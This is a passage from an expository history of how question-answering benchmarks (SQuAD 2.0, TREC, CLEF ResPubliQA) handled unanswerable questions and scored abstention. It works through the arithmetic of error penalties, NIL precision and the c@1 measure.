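# A history of unanswerable questions in machine reading and question-answering datasets

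## What makes a question unanswerable, and when does it pay to decline?

Question answering is the branch of computing concerned with programs that answer questions posed in ordinary language. Researchers compare these programs on datasets, which are fixed collections of questions whose answers people have already checked. In many datasets every question has an answer, which makes the test easier than it looks. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) pointed out in *Know What You Don't Know* that a program then only has to pick the phrase in a text that seems most related to the question, without checking that the text supports it as an answer. Since 2001, some test designers have added questions that a program should decline to answer.

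Whether a question has an answer depends partly on where the program may look for one. In machine reading, also called reading comprehension, the program must answer from a passage supplied with the question. In open question answering, it receives only the question. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) compares one version of this task to an open-book exam, because the program can search a large collection of documents. In the other version, which is closer to a closed-book exam, a language model must answer from what it has stored in its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

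### Five reasons to decline

The simplest reason a question is unanswerable is that the source lacks the answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues give the example of a passage about the Endangered Species Act that mentions "a 1937 treaty" protecting right and gray whales, paired with the question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" A program with access to other sources on whaling law could find the name, but it isn't in the passage. The passage does contain "Bald Eagle Protection Act", a plausible but incorrect answer. *QA Dataset Explosion* (Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein, 2021), a survey of the field's datasets, also defines unanswerable questions relative to the text, as questions about the same text as the ordinary ones but with no answer in it.

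A question with a false premise remains unanswerable however many documents are available. "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" has no answer because there are no winged leopards. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses this example in its grading instructions, which accept either a refusal or a reply that points out the mistake, even if the reply then answers a corrected version of the question.

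Some questions have a sound premise but no known answer. Julius Caesar had a definite number of hairs on his head the morning he died, but no one counted them, so adding detail to the question would not make it answerable. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which pools 20 datasets to test when language models decline to answer, describes these as questions without a documented, commonly agreed answer.

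An underspecified question can become answerable when detail is added. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" The dose depends on the dog's weight, so the useful response is to ask for it. Often the missing detail is the date. Roberts and colleagues hand-checked 150 answers that an automatic grader had marked wrong and found that 17 of the questions had no settled answer without more context. One asked for the latest version of Microsoft Office 2010, which depends on when the question is asked. Underspecified questions are common among people who want to know the answer. Rogers and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly half of the questions in Natural Questions, a dataset of Google Search queries, are ambiguous.

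The last case is a question whose answer exists but which this particular system does not have. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of its first author's birthday. He knows the date, but a language model has no record of it if its training text never mentioned it. The question is strictly answerable, and a test will usually grade it as such, but the system may still do better to decline.

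These cases overlap, as Kirichenko and colleagues acknowledge about their own categories, which also include questions of opinion and questions about events after a model's training. The Office question is underspecified when a person leaves out the date, and a model whose training ended too early can't answer it. Distinguishing the cases is still useful. *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) argues against treating unanswerable questions as one class, and its experts sorted 573 of them by cause: the question was about something no privacy policy would cover, its wording was ambiguous or vague, or the policy didn't address something that other policies did. A user would want a different reply in each case, and a policy's silence is itself worth reporting.

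### "There is no answer" and "I don't know"

An abstention can be a claim about the source or about the system. "The passage does not name the treaty" is a no-answer claim about the source, and anyone can check it by reading the passage. "I don't know" is about the system, and it can be the right reply from a weak program even when the passage names the treaty.

*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) separates two reasons for not answering: no system or person could get the answer from the passage, or this particular system would get it wrong. To test whether skill at recognising one carries over to the other, Kamath and colleagues trained a reading model only on answerable questions and a second program to predict its mistakes. On a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions, the pair could answer 56% while staying 80% accurate, compared with 48%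 when the model's own probabilities decided what to skip. But when they used the second program's confidence score to flag unanswerable questions, it scored only 54.0% even with the most favourable cutoff, against 48.9% for a baseline that always guesses the more common class. Training the reading model on unanswerable questions also made almost no difference to how well the pair predicted its errors.

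That reading model had never been given an unanswerable question, so its failure to spot them is not very surprising. More telling evidence comes from a recent study, *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026), which tested how well five language models' confidence in their answers predicted whether those answers were right and whether the questions were answerable. It used AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, at 0.64 to 0.84, but separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones at only 0.54 to 0.67. The models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and got at most 42% of the answerable questions right. Still, larger models were not consistently better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable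 ones, and the largest had the lowest score, 0.54. Asking a model directly whether it could answer worked much better for some of them, reaching 0.88 for one, so the information was sometimes available, though not in the confidence score that most abstention methods use.

### What an error costs

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for an error, where L is the error penalty. A system has a best answer with probability p of being right. If it answers, it expects to earn

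p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p(1 + L) − L.

Abstaining earns 0. Answering is therefore the better bet when p(1 + L) is greater than L, or

p > L / (1 + L).

The quantity on the right is the correctness threshold. It is 0 when errors carry no penalty and approaches 1 as the penalty grows. The last column below shows the result for a system that is 60% likely to be right and answers regardless of the threshold.

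| Error penalty L | Correctness threshold | Expected score for answering at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 |

The top row is ordinary accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly. Guessing can only help this score. A random guess at a stranger's birthday has about one chance in 365 of earning a point, while abstaining earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the system's beliefs about the correct answer. They use the four penalties in the table for their own experiments, which state the penalty in the question itself (an open rubric). They also show that a penalty of L per error creates the same incentives as awarding L/(1 + L) of a point for every abstention, so deducting 3 points per error calls for the same behaviour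 as giving 75% credit for abstaining.

The same arithmetic applies when training a model. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a scheme that gives a language model +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has probability p of being correct, its expected reward for answering is 2p − 1, so declining has the higher expected reward whenever p is below 0.5.

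Engineers working on pattern recognition, such as programs that read printed characters, had long needed to decide when a machine should reject an input it could not classify safely. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave an optimum rule for rejecting and worked out how the error rate falls as the rejection rate rises. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a penalty of 1 for an error and c for a rejection, so the system should reject when its most probable label has a probability of 1 − c or less. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the system should make a prediction only if that probability is above 0.8. On the question-answering scale, an abstention scores 1 point less than a correct answer, and an error scores 1 + L less. Dividing by 1 + L gives c =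 1/(1 + L), so 1 − c is the same correctness threshold as before, and c = 0.2 corresponds to L = 4.

### Knowing the odds

The rule depends on p, which a real system can only estimate. Chow assumed the true probabilities were known. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), later work by Fumera and colleagues found that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are badly off.

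Calibration is the agreement between how confident a system is and how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues use the statistician Philip Dawid's example of a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Kamath and colleagues' reading model was underconfident on the kind of question it had trained on and overconfident on unfamiliar kinds. When it put a probability of 0.6 on its answer, it was right about 80% of the time on familiar questions and about 45% of the time on unfamiliar ones. Under the rule, the threshold is 0.5 when L = 1, so the model answers at this confidence and loses an average of a tenth of a point on each unfamiliar question. When L = 3, the threshold is 0.75, so it abstains and forgoes an average of a fifth of a point on each familiar question.

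Good calibration is not enough for good decisions, though. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A system also has to rank its likely successes above its likely failures, and adjusting the cutoff cannot repair a bad ranking. A better ranking still doesn't determine where the cutoff should go. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training a detector of unanswerable questions. The detector with the better ranking raised the overall score of both language models tested, by 1.9 and 4.0 points, because it let through more correct answers. It also let through more answers to unanswerable questions. Zhang and colleagues had chosen the cutoffs to maximise the overall score, so the balance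 between withholding correct answers and answering unanswerable questions depended on how the score weighted each mistake.

### How many questions have no answer

A test can also reward declining without penalizing errors, by including unanswerable questions and giving a point for correctly identifying them. If the question has no answer with probability q, and the system's best answer is correct with probability p, declining earns q points on average and answering earns p. The system therefore gains by declining only if q is greater than p, and there is no fixed confidence threshold for answering. A system that gives its best answer a 20% chance of being correct should decline if it puts the chance of no answer at 25%, and should answer if it puts that chance at 15%.

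Before the system reads anything, q is the share of unanswerable questions in the test. That share was about 4% in the 2007 TREC competition, where 16 of 360 short factual questions were unanswerable (Dang, Kelly and Lin, *Overview of the TREC 2007 Question Answering Track*, 2007), but about half in SQuAD 2.0, the dataset that Rajpurkar and colleagues built.

Suppose a system gets 60% of answerable questions right but cannot tell which questions are unanswerable. If 4% of the test is unanswerable, the system scores 57.6% by answering everything and 4% by declining everything. If half the test is unanswerable, it scores 30% by answering everything and 50% by declining everything. On the first test, it should decline a question only when its best answer would have less than about a 4% chance of being right if the question were answerable. On the second, answering can never give it a higher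 expected score than declining, even if it gets every answerable question right.

A modest detector might catch half of the unanswerable questions and wrongly flag 5% of the answerable ones. On a test of 1,000 questions, 4% of them unanswerable, adding this detector to the system gains 20 points from the 40 unanswerable questions. But it also flags 48 answerable questions, about 29 of which the system would have got right, so the score falls by 9 points overall. The loss would be smaller if the false alarms fell mostly on questions the system was going to get wrong anyway. On a test where 50% of the questions are unanswerable, the same detector gains 250 points and loses 15. A team therefore has good reason to use the detector only on the second test.

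Using the share of unanswerable questions as an incentive to decline is a problem because that share is specific to the test. A cutoff that suits a test where half the questions are unanswerable will make a system decline too often where nearly all of them have answers. Rajpurkar and colleagues saw a mild form of this in their own dataset, where a third of the training questions and about half of the test questions were unanswerable. Models did slightly better with a tuned cutoff than when they gave whichever response they rated most probable, which Rajpurkar and colleagues suggested was due to the change in proportions.

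A test can use both methods. If it deducts L points for every error, including false no-answer claims, claiming that there is no answer is still better than answering whenever q is greater than p. But "I don't know", worth 0, beats both when p and q are both below L/(1 + L). A system with p = 0.4 and q = 0.35 should answer when there is no penalty for errors and say "I don't know" when each error loses a point. Without a penalty, there is never a reason to choose "I don't know" over the likelier of the other two. Many tests do not distinguish between the two kinds of abstention. Rajpurkar and colleagues gave full marks for any abstention on an unanswerable question, so a system that was merely unsure earned as much as one that had established that the answer was missing.

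## What happened when TREC stopped guaranteeing an answer?

The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) is a series of workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since the early 1990s. Research groups run their systems on the same documents, and NIST scores the results. In 1999 TREC added a track, or shared task, for question answering. Participants received a large collection of news articles and a set of short factual questions, such as "Who invented the paper clip?" For each question, a system returned up to five pieces of text, best guess first, and named the article each came from. Human assessors then read the responses.

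For the first two years, NIST guaranteed that every question had an answer in the collection. Voorhees (2001), in *The TREC Question Answering Track*, reported that the best systems answered about 70% of the questions in 1999 and about 65% in 2000, when the questions were harder and came from real users. NIST dropped the guarantee in 2001. Systems could then return the string "NIL" to indicate that the collection held no answer. CLEF, TREC's European counterpart, also used this label. NIST's *Proceedings* (2001) list the removal of the guarantee among several changes meant to make the task more realistic and difficult.

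NIL meant that the collection contained no answer, whether or not one existed elsewhere. *An Overview of Evaluation Methods in TREC Ad Hoc Information Retrieval* (Teufel, 2007) describes a system that got no credit for correctly naming the current governor of Texas, because the articles were old and only the governor of the late 1980s counted. By 2002 most systems also searched the web, and some found their answer there first and then looked for a news article to attach to it. Such a system could find a good answer to a question whose correct response was NIL, but it earned nothing if the attached article didn't support that answer.

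### How assessors decided that an answer was missing

Proving that a fact appears nowhere in a million articles is much harder than finding it once, so NIST checked in two ways. An assessor searched the collection while preparing the questions, and the competing systems' answers then served as a second search. NIL was the correct response only if the assessor had found no answer and no system had returned a correct one with an article to support it. NIST applied this rule in 2001, and *Evaluating the Evaluation* (Voorhees, 2003) gives the same rule for 2002.

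The second check changed some labels. According to NIST's *Main Task* (2002), participants found correct answers to some of the 2001 questions for which NIST's assessors had found none. A system that returned NIL for one of those questions therefore lost the point.

Some answers probably escaped both checks. Dang and colleagues reported that in 2007 the assessors knew the answers to 26 questions that none of the 51 submitted runs got right (a run is one complete set of responses from a system). That is about one in 13 of the 344 answerable questions. If the systems were equally likely to miss an answer that the assessors had overlooked, they would have missed about one in 13 of those answers too, and NIST would have labelled the corresponding questions unanswerable. The real proportion is probably higher, since an answer that is hard for a person to find is often hard for a program too.

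The label also depended on what the assessors accepted as an answer. In 2002 three assessors independently judged each of 15,948 distinct responses. They disagreed about 1,886 of them, half of all the responses that at least one assessor had judged something other than "wrong". For 174 responses, one assessor chose "right" and the other two chose "wrong". NIST settled these disputes, but when the disputed response was the only candidate, its decision also determined whether the question had an answer. NIST was therefore sensible to describe questions with this label as having no *known* answer.

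In 2001, 49 of the 492 questions were unanswerable, after NIST had removed eight faulty questions from the original 500. In 2002, 46 of 500 were, and NIST's *2003 QA Main Task* (2003) lists 30 for 2003. In 2004 there were 22 among 230 short factual questions, or almost 10%. The share fell by about half in 2005, to 17 of 362, and stayed near that level, with 17 of 403 in 2006 and 16 of 360 in 2007.

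A change in how assessors wrote the questions probably explains the drop. In 2004 they mostly wrote down what they wanted to know about a topic before searching the collection. Voorhees reports in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* that NIST then heavily edited these lists and cut many questions because the collection didn't answer them. In 2005 the assessors searched first and wrote questions whose answers they had already seen, while trying to phrase them as if they hadn't. Voorhees and Dang explain in *Overview of the TREC 2005 Question Answering Track* that the earlier method had made many of the question sets unusable. Some of the discarded questions would have been ideal for testing abstention, though, because the assessors had written them without knowing whether the collection contained an answer. The share of unanswerable questions at TREC reflected what NIST chose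 to keep, so it is a poor measure of how often a real question has no answer in the news.

### One NIL among five guesses

When TREC introduced NIL in 2001, systems could still give up to five responses to each question. The score for a question was the reciprocal of the rank of the first correct response, from 1 for first place to 1/5 for fifth, or 0 if no response was correct. A run's score was the average over all questions, called the mean reciprocal rank. NIL could be one of the five responses, according to the submission format in NIST's *Question Answering Collections*.

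A system could therefore avoid choosing between answering and declining by listing four candidate answers and putting NIL fifth on every question. This would gain 1/5 of a point on each of the 49 unanswerable questions and lose 1/5 of a point on each question where the fifth candidate would have been the first correct one. The total score would rise if there were fewer than 49 questions of the second kind, even if the system couldn't recognise a missing answer.

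Some groups tried to recognise questions that had no answer. QUANTUM, a system from the University of Montreal, scored each candidate answer and took a sharp drop in score between candidates as a sign that there might be no answer. But Teufel reports that only five systems in 2001 were right more than a quarter of the time when they returned NIL (no answer), and that later years were similar. Teufel also points out that mean reciprocal rank gives no credit to systems "which know that they do not know". A system scored 0 on a question whether it left it blank or gave five wrong answers.

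### Ranking answers by confidence

In 2002 NIST allowed only one response per question, either an exact answer or NIL. It also asked each system to rank its 500 responses from most to least confident. Voorhees explains that a system needs to recognise when it does not know, because in many applications a wrong answer is much worse than "Don't know".

The new measure was the confidence-weighted score. It takes the first i responses in the list, works out what share of them is correct, and averages that share over every value of i. For Q questions,

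score = (1/Q) × [c(1)/1 + c(2)/2 + … + c(Q)/Q],

where c(i) is the number of correct responses among the first i.

Suppose a system answers three questions and gets two right. Its score depends on where the wrong answer falls in the order. If the wrong answer is last, the shares correct after each answer are 1/1, 2/2 and 2/3, and the score, their average, is 0.889. If it is first, the shares are 0/1, 1/2 and 2/3, and the score is 0.389.

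This affected the results. A run called exactanswer got 54.2% of the questions right but scored higher than pris2002, which got 58.0% right, or 19 more questions. Two other runs scored 0.434 and 0.433, although one had 28 more correct answers than the other.

The confidence-weighted score depended heavily on the top of the list. A correct response at rank r raises the share of correct responses at every rank from r onwards, so it adds (1/Q) × (1/r + 1/(r+1) + … + 1/Q) to the score. With 500 questions, a correct response adds about 0.0136 in first place and 0.000004 in last place, a ratio of about 3,400 to 1. A disputed judgment near the top could therefore change a run's score considerably. Voorhees tested this by rescoring the runs with different assessors' judgments and measuring how well each new ranking agreed with the official one, where 1 means identical order. Agreement averaged 0.930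 for the confidence-weighted score and 0.945 for a simple count of correct answers, both above the 0.9 that NIST treated as acceptable.

The measure rewarded a system for accurately estimating its confidence in its answers, but gave no credit for abstaining. Every question needed a response, and a wrong answer in 500th place scored the same as a false NIL there. A system could move an answer it rated as probably wrong to the bottom of the list, but gained nothing by withholding it, so a user would still have received the wrong answer.

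The scoring also gave developers little incentive to handle NIL responses well. Voorhees found that many systems returned NIL because they had failed to find an answer, without being confident that none existed, and so ranked their NILs last. A system that identified all 46 unanswerable questions but ranked them last would have added less than 0.005 to its score, compared with 0.31 if it had ranked them first. Ranking them first required more confidence that those answers were missing than in any answer the system had found, and few systems could have justified such confidence. Apart from the winning run, from Language Computer Corporation, the leading runs were poor at recognising unanswerable questions.

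### NIL precision and recall

From 2003 the main score for short factual questions was accuracy, with one response per question and no ranking. NIST also reported two figures for how well systems recognised missing answers, but these did not count towards the score. NIL precision is the share of a system's NIL responses that were correct. NIL recall is the share of unanswerable questions for which the system returned NIL. A system that always returns NIL has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of test questions that are unanswerable. If a system never returns NIL, its recall is zero and its precision is undefined.

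These figures can be used to estimate how many NILs a system returned. In 2007 a run from the University of Lethbridge had a recall of 0.500, which is 8 of the 16 unanswerable questions, and a precision of 0.052. It therefore returned about 154 NILs (8 divided by 0.052) on a test of 360 questions. The table below shows the same calculation for other runs. Its last column gives how many NILs would have been correct, on average, if the system had returned the same number on randomly chosen questions.

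| Year and group | Accuracy | NIL precision | NIL recall | Correct NILs | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004, Language Computer Corporation | 77.0% | 0.857 | 0.545 | 12 of 14 | 1.3 |
| 2004, University of Wales, Bangor | 64.3% | 0.247 | 0.864 | 19 of 77 | 7.4 |
| 2005, Language Computer Corporation | 71.3% | 0.643 | 0.529 | 9 of 14 | 0.7 |
| 2005, National University of Singapore | 66.6% | 0.148 | 0.529 | 9 of 61 | 2.9 |
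| 2006, Chinese University of Hong Kong | 39.0% | 0.107 | 0.353 | 6 of 56 | 2.4 |
| 2007, University of Lethbridge | 25.8% | 0.052 | 0.500 | 8 of about 154 | 6.8 |

The most accurate runs of the last two years are missing from the table because they had no correct NILs. Dang, Lin and Kelly report in *Overview of the TREC 2006 Question Answering Track* that the best run that year, with 57.8% accuracy, returned NIL at least once and was wrong every time, while the second-best never returned it. In 2007 the best run, from Lymba Corporation, reached 70.6% accuracy but was also wrong whenever it returned NIL, and the second-best run had no correct NILs either.

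### Scoring or technology?

Lethbridge's system caught half of the 16 unanswerable questions in the test. But it returned NIL on about 43% of all the questions, so it would have caught about 43% of the unanswerable ones by picking at random. The difference is roughly one question, which is no evidence that the system could recognise a missing answer. Some systems did worse than chance. In 2004, almost 10% of the questions were unanswerable, but three of the ten leading groups submitted runs in which only 4.2% to 8.3% of the NIL responses were correct.

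This suggests that the technology was weak, as do the results from earlier years. Unanswerable questions made up about a tenth of the test in 2001 and 2002, so systems had much more to gain from spotting them than in 2007, but most still couldn't.

Language Computer showed that the task was possible. Its 2004 run returned NIL only 14 times and was right 12 times, and its 2005 run was right 9 times out of 14. Accuracy scoring probably doesn't explain why correct NILs disappeared from the top runs in 2006, since the scoring rule for these questions was much the same as in 2005 and the share of unanswerable questions barely changed. But the test had become harder in other ways. Systems now had to find the most up-to-date answer in the collection, and Dang and colleagues say the questions needed more reasoning and assessors had become stricter about inexact answers.

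The incentive to handle unanswerable questions had also been shrinking. TREC's final score combined short factual questions with two other types, one asking for lists and the other for any further interesting information. In 2004 the factual questions counted for half of the score, so handling all 22 unanswerable ones correctly was worth 4.8 points out of 100. In 2006 the factual questions counted for a third, and handling all 17 unanswerable ones correctly was worth about 1.4 points, so a team with limited time had more to gain from other work.

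Accuracy also set a high standard for any team that did try, because false NILs give up correct answers. If a fraction P of a system's NILs are right, and its best answers to the other questions would have been right a fraction a of the time, each NIL gains P points on average and gives up (1 − P)a. Returning NIL raises the score only if

P > a / (1 + a).

Lymba's system answered 254 of the 344 answerable questions correctly in 2007, or 74%. Assuming it would have had the same success rate on the questions it wrongly marked NIL, it needed a NIL precision above 0.42 for those answers to raise its accuracy. Among the ten leading groups each year from 2004 to 2007, only Language Computer's runs in 2004 and 2005 were that precise. A strong system with an ordinary detector was therefore right not to answer NIL. The published tables show only each group's most accurate run, so they would omit a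 run that lost accuracy by answering NIL more often than the group's best run.

The calculation was different for a weak system that found no candidate answer. It lost nothing by answering NIL, so a was zero and any correct NIL raised its score. Voorhees had noticed this "found nothing" use of NIL in 2002. Lethbridge's eight correct NILs added 2.2 percentage points to its accuracy. Without them it would have fallen behind Concordia University, whose run scored 25.6% with no correct NILs. But if as few as one in 18 of Lethbridge's false NILs had replaced a correct answer, answering NIL would have brought it no net gain.

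Both explanations therefore hold, but for different systems. Most systems detected missing answers so poorly that no scoring rule would have made their NILs reliable. But scoring by accuracy encouraged the builders of weak systems to use NIL as a default, and gave the builders of strong ones little reason to develop a better detector. It also treated a false NIL and a wrong answer as equally bad, although a false NIL might make a reader stop looking, while a wrong answer gives them something false to believe.

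The 2004 results show how much this last choice could matter. Language Computer's run had 177 correct responses, 2 false NILs and 51 wrong answers, counting as wrong any answer that was inexact or lacked a supporting article. Bangor's had 148 correct responses, 58 false NILs and 24 wrong answers. Language Computer's accuracy was almost 13 percentage points higher. Suppose each wrong answer had lost L points and a false NIL had scored 0, like an ordinary abstention. The totals would have been 177 − 51L and 148 − 24L, so Bangor would have been ahead for any L above 1.07. With L = 3, Bangor would have had 76 points and Language Computer 24.

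When Bangor's system gave an answer, it was right 84% of the time, compared with 76% for Language Computer's, but a ranking by accuracy did not reflect this. It would still be unfair to call Bangor's the better system based on these figures, because Language Computer might well have declined to answer more often if errors had carried a penalty.

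## What happened when competitions stopped treating silence as failure?

The Cross Language Evaluation Forum (CLEF) ran a question-answering track from 2003 to 2015. It covered many European languages, sometimes with the question in one language and the documents in another. Forner, Giampiccolo and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Multilingual Question Answering Systems at CLEF* that the organisers took their basic procedure from TREC. In 2003 a system could give up to three ranked answers per question, and from 2004 to 2008 the main score was accuracy. Systems could return NIL, but, as at TREC, this earned nothing when the question had an answer.

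A pilot task in 2004 tried a different score, K1. Each answer came with a confidence between 0 and 1. The score added up the confidences of the right answers, subtracted those of the wrong ones, and divided by the number of questions. A system could skip a question by giving its answer a confidence of 0. Forner and colleagues object that K1 is hard to interpret, because a positive score doesn't mean that a run had more right answers than wrong ones. K1 also rewards exaggerated confidence, although it was meant to draw out honest confidence. A system that has probability p of being right and states confidence s expects to earn s(2p − 1), so it does best by stating 1 whenever p is above 0.5 and 0 whenever p is below.

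### Checking an answer before giving it

Most systems of the period retrieved passages, extracted candidate answers from them and then ranked the candidates. In *A Simple Measure to Assess Non-response*, Peñas and Rodrigo (2011) point out that errors accumulate across these steps. If each of the three works 80% of the time, the system answers only about 51% of questions correctly (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). They say this is why most TREC and CLEF systems could not exceed about 60% accuracy. A separate program that checked the top-ranked candidate could make the system look for another or give no answer.

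From 2006 to 2008, CLEF ran the Answer Validation Exercise, a competition for programs that judged whether a candidate answer was correct, given a supporting text. The usual method was to combine the question and the candidate into a statement, then decide whether the text supported it. For example, "What is the capital of Japan?" and "Kyoto" would become "The capital of Japan is Kyoto".

The first exercise scored programs on how well they picked out the correct answers. In 2007 the organisers also wanted to know how much a question-answering system would gain from a good validator, so they gave credit for rejecting wrong answers. They assumed that the system could try those questions again and succeed as often as the validator had in selecting correct answers. Peñas and Rodrigo say this idea was the starting point for their measure, which CLEF adopted in 2009.

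### A blank is not a NIL

The 2009 competition, ResPubliQA, had 500 questions about European Union legislation. For each one, systems returned a single paragraph from a collection of about 10,700 documents, which existed in eight languages. According to the campaign overview in *Multilingual Information Access Evaluation I* (edited by Peters, Di Nunzio and colleagues, 2010), the organisers wrote 600 questions and kept 500 after checking that each had an answer in every language. The checking took a lot of work because the translations did not always match. For example, one English document said that cotton loses 4% of its weight after treatment with formic acid, while the Romanian version said 3%.

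Every question in the test had an answer, so a claim that the answer was missing would always have been false. But systems could leave a question blank by returning "NOA", for "no answer", which meant only that the system preferred not to respond. The following year's ResPubliQA guidelines (2010) warn that NOA is "not to be confused with the traditional NIL response", which they describe as the response of a system that could not find an answer. Many TREC systems had used NIL that way, although it was meant as a claim that the collection held no answer.

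A system that left a question blank could also submit the paragraph it would have returned. Assessors judged these withheld answers along with the others, so the organisers could see whether a system had been right to keep them back. TREC's organisers could not check this from NIL results, because a false NIL did not show what the system would otherwise have answered.

Because ResPubliQA dropped unanswerable questions, it could test whether a system could predict when it was likely to be wrong, but it could no longer test whether the system could detect that an answer was missing.

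### What is a blank worth?

The new measure was c@1, short for "correctness at one". For a test of n questions, with c right answers and u blanks,

c@1 = (c/n) × (1 + u/n).

The score equals ordinary accuracy when a system answers every question and 0 when it answers none. Otherwise, each unanswered question earns c/n of a point, as though the system would have got that proportion of them right.

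Suppose a system answers all of 100 questions, gets 60 right and scores 0.60. A validator then withholds 20 of its answers, 5 of them right and 15 wrong. That leaves 55 right answers and raises the score to 0.55 × 1.20 = 0.66. Withholding 20 answers at random would have removed about 12 right ones and lowered the score to about 0.48 × 1.20 = 0.576. So a system can't raise its score just by leaving blanks. In this example, the score would have stayed at 0.60 if 10 of the 20 withheld answers had been right.

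The obvious alternative was to subtract the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones and divide by n, the total number of questions. Peñas and Rodrigo show that this ranks systems in the same order as c/n + 0.5 × u/n, where c is the number of correct answers and u is the number of questions left blank, so it amounts to giving half a point for every blank. They call the choice of half a point arbitrary, and think it unfair that a blank is worth the same to every system regardless of how well it does on the questions it answers.

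Peñas and Rodrigo then consider other ways to estimate how many of the skipped questions a system would have got right. Assuming none makes the measure accuracy again, while assuming all gives full marks to a system that answers nothing. Using the success rate on the answered questions turns the measure into precision, so a system could answer one easy question, skip the other 99 and score 1. Using the error rate on the answered questions is worse, because a system could answer one question wrongly, skip the other 99 and score 0.99. They conclude that only c/n, the proportion of all questions answered correctly, gives a sensible measure.

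That conclusion is too strong, since they tried five alternatives and did not rule out others. In objecting to a fixed value, they also overlook that half a point per blank reflects a definite judgment that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. Someone who thinks errors are worse can choose a higher value, whereas a value that depends on the system's own score reflects no fixed judgment about errors.

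### Weaker systems should guess more

The effect shows up in the decision about a single question. Suppose a system has c right answers elsewhere and u blanks, including the question it is considering. If it leaves the question blank, it scores

c(n + u)/n².

If it answers instead, with probability p of being right, it expects to score

(c + p)(n + u − 1)/n².

The second is larger when

p > c/(n + u − 1).

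The correctness threshold under c@1 rises with the number of questions the system gets right. The table shows the threshold for three systems on a 100-question test, along with the fixed error penalty L that would produce the same threshold.

| Right answers | Blanks | Correctness threshold | Equivalent penalty L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.17 | 0.2 |
| 55 | 20 | 0.46 | 0.9 |
| 80 | 10 | 0.73 | 2.8 |

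To score best, the weakest system should answer even with a 20% chance of being right, while the strongest should decline to answer even at 70%. This makes no sense for a person relying on the answers, because an error about a legal deadline does the same damage whichever system makes it. The system that makes the most errors should answer least readily. The threshold also depends on the other questions in the test, so adding easy questions makes it better to decline the hard ones.

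Peñas and Rodrigo recommended c@1 for multiple-choice reading tests, and CLEF kept it when the track switched to them in 2011. In the new tests, called QA4MRE (Question Answering for Machine Reading Evaluation), systems answered questions about a single document, with a collection of related documents as background. The incentive to guess is more obvious in multiple choice, because a blind guess among five options is right 20% of the time. A system with 15 right answers and 40 blanks on 100 questions gains on average from answering whenever its chance of being right is above 0.11, so it should fill in its blanks at random. Under a score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, that threshold is always 0.5, and random guessing would lower the system's expected score.

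Liu, Moffat and colleagues note another limit in *Quit While Ahead* (2016), that c@1 applies only where each question has a single correct answer. This is slightly too strict, since ResPubliQA's assessors accepted different correct answers to the same question, but c@1 does need every question to have at least one. If half of a test is unanswerable, a perfect system that answers every answerable question correctly and leaves the rest blank scores 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. For that system to score 1, the organisers would have to bring back NIL and count it as a right answer.

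### Does c@1 tell systems apart?

A measure is of little use if its rankings depend on which questions are in the test, so Peñas and Rodrigo checked c@1 on 44 runs from the 2009 campaign, including some simple baselines the organisers had built for comparison. For each pair of runs, they drew 100 random sets of 250 questions and counted how often the order of the two runs went against the majority result, treating small differences as ties. c@1 was about as stable as accuracy, perhaps slightly more so. Both produced fewer such reversals than the right-minus-wrong score as the share of ties grew.

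Their other test compared each pair of runs on two separate sets of 250 questions. It measured how far apart two runs had to score on one set for there to be a 95% chance that the other set would rank them in the same order.

| Measure | Difference needed | Comparisons that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.09 | 55.0% |
| c@1 | 0.09 | 58.4% |
| Right minus wrong | 0.17 | 59.3% |

Right minus wrong seems to need almost twice the difference, but its scale runs from −1 to 1, twice the length of the others, so the 0.17 becomes 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scale also matters in the first test because Peñas and Rodrigo defined a tie as a percentage of the higher score, which means little for scores near zero. Agreement between c@1 and accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, since ten of the 28 participants' runs and most of the baselines left nothing blank, so the two measures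 are identical for those runs. The tests show that c@1 is reliable enough for a competition, but they give no good reason to prefer it to right minus wrong.

### What the participants did with the option

Eleven groups took part in ResPubliQA in 2009. According to the results in the volume from Peters and colleagues, eight groups left at least one question blank, though two of the eight did so only once. Blanks appeared in 18 of the 28 runs and made up 8% of all responses. Three runs accounted for about 60% of the blanks.

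For 387 of the 1,123 blanks, the group also submitted the answer that its system had withheld, and 275 of these answers (71%) were wrong. This alone doesn't show good judgment, because many of the answers that the systems did give were wrong too. The table compares the error rates of withheld and given answers for the groups that submitted most of the withheld answers, combining each group's two runs. The last two columns give the score that the group's better run would have received if it had returned its withheld answers, and its actual c@1.

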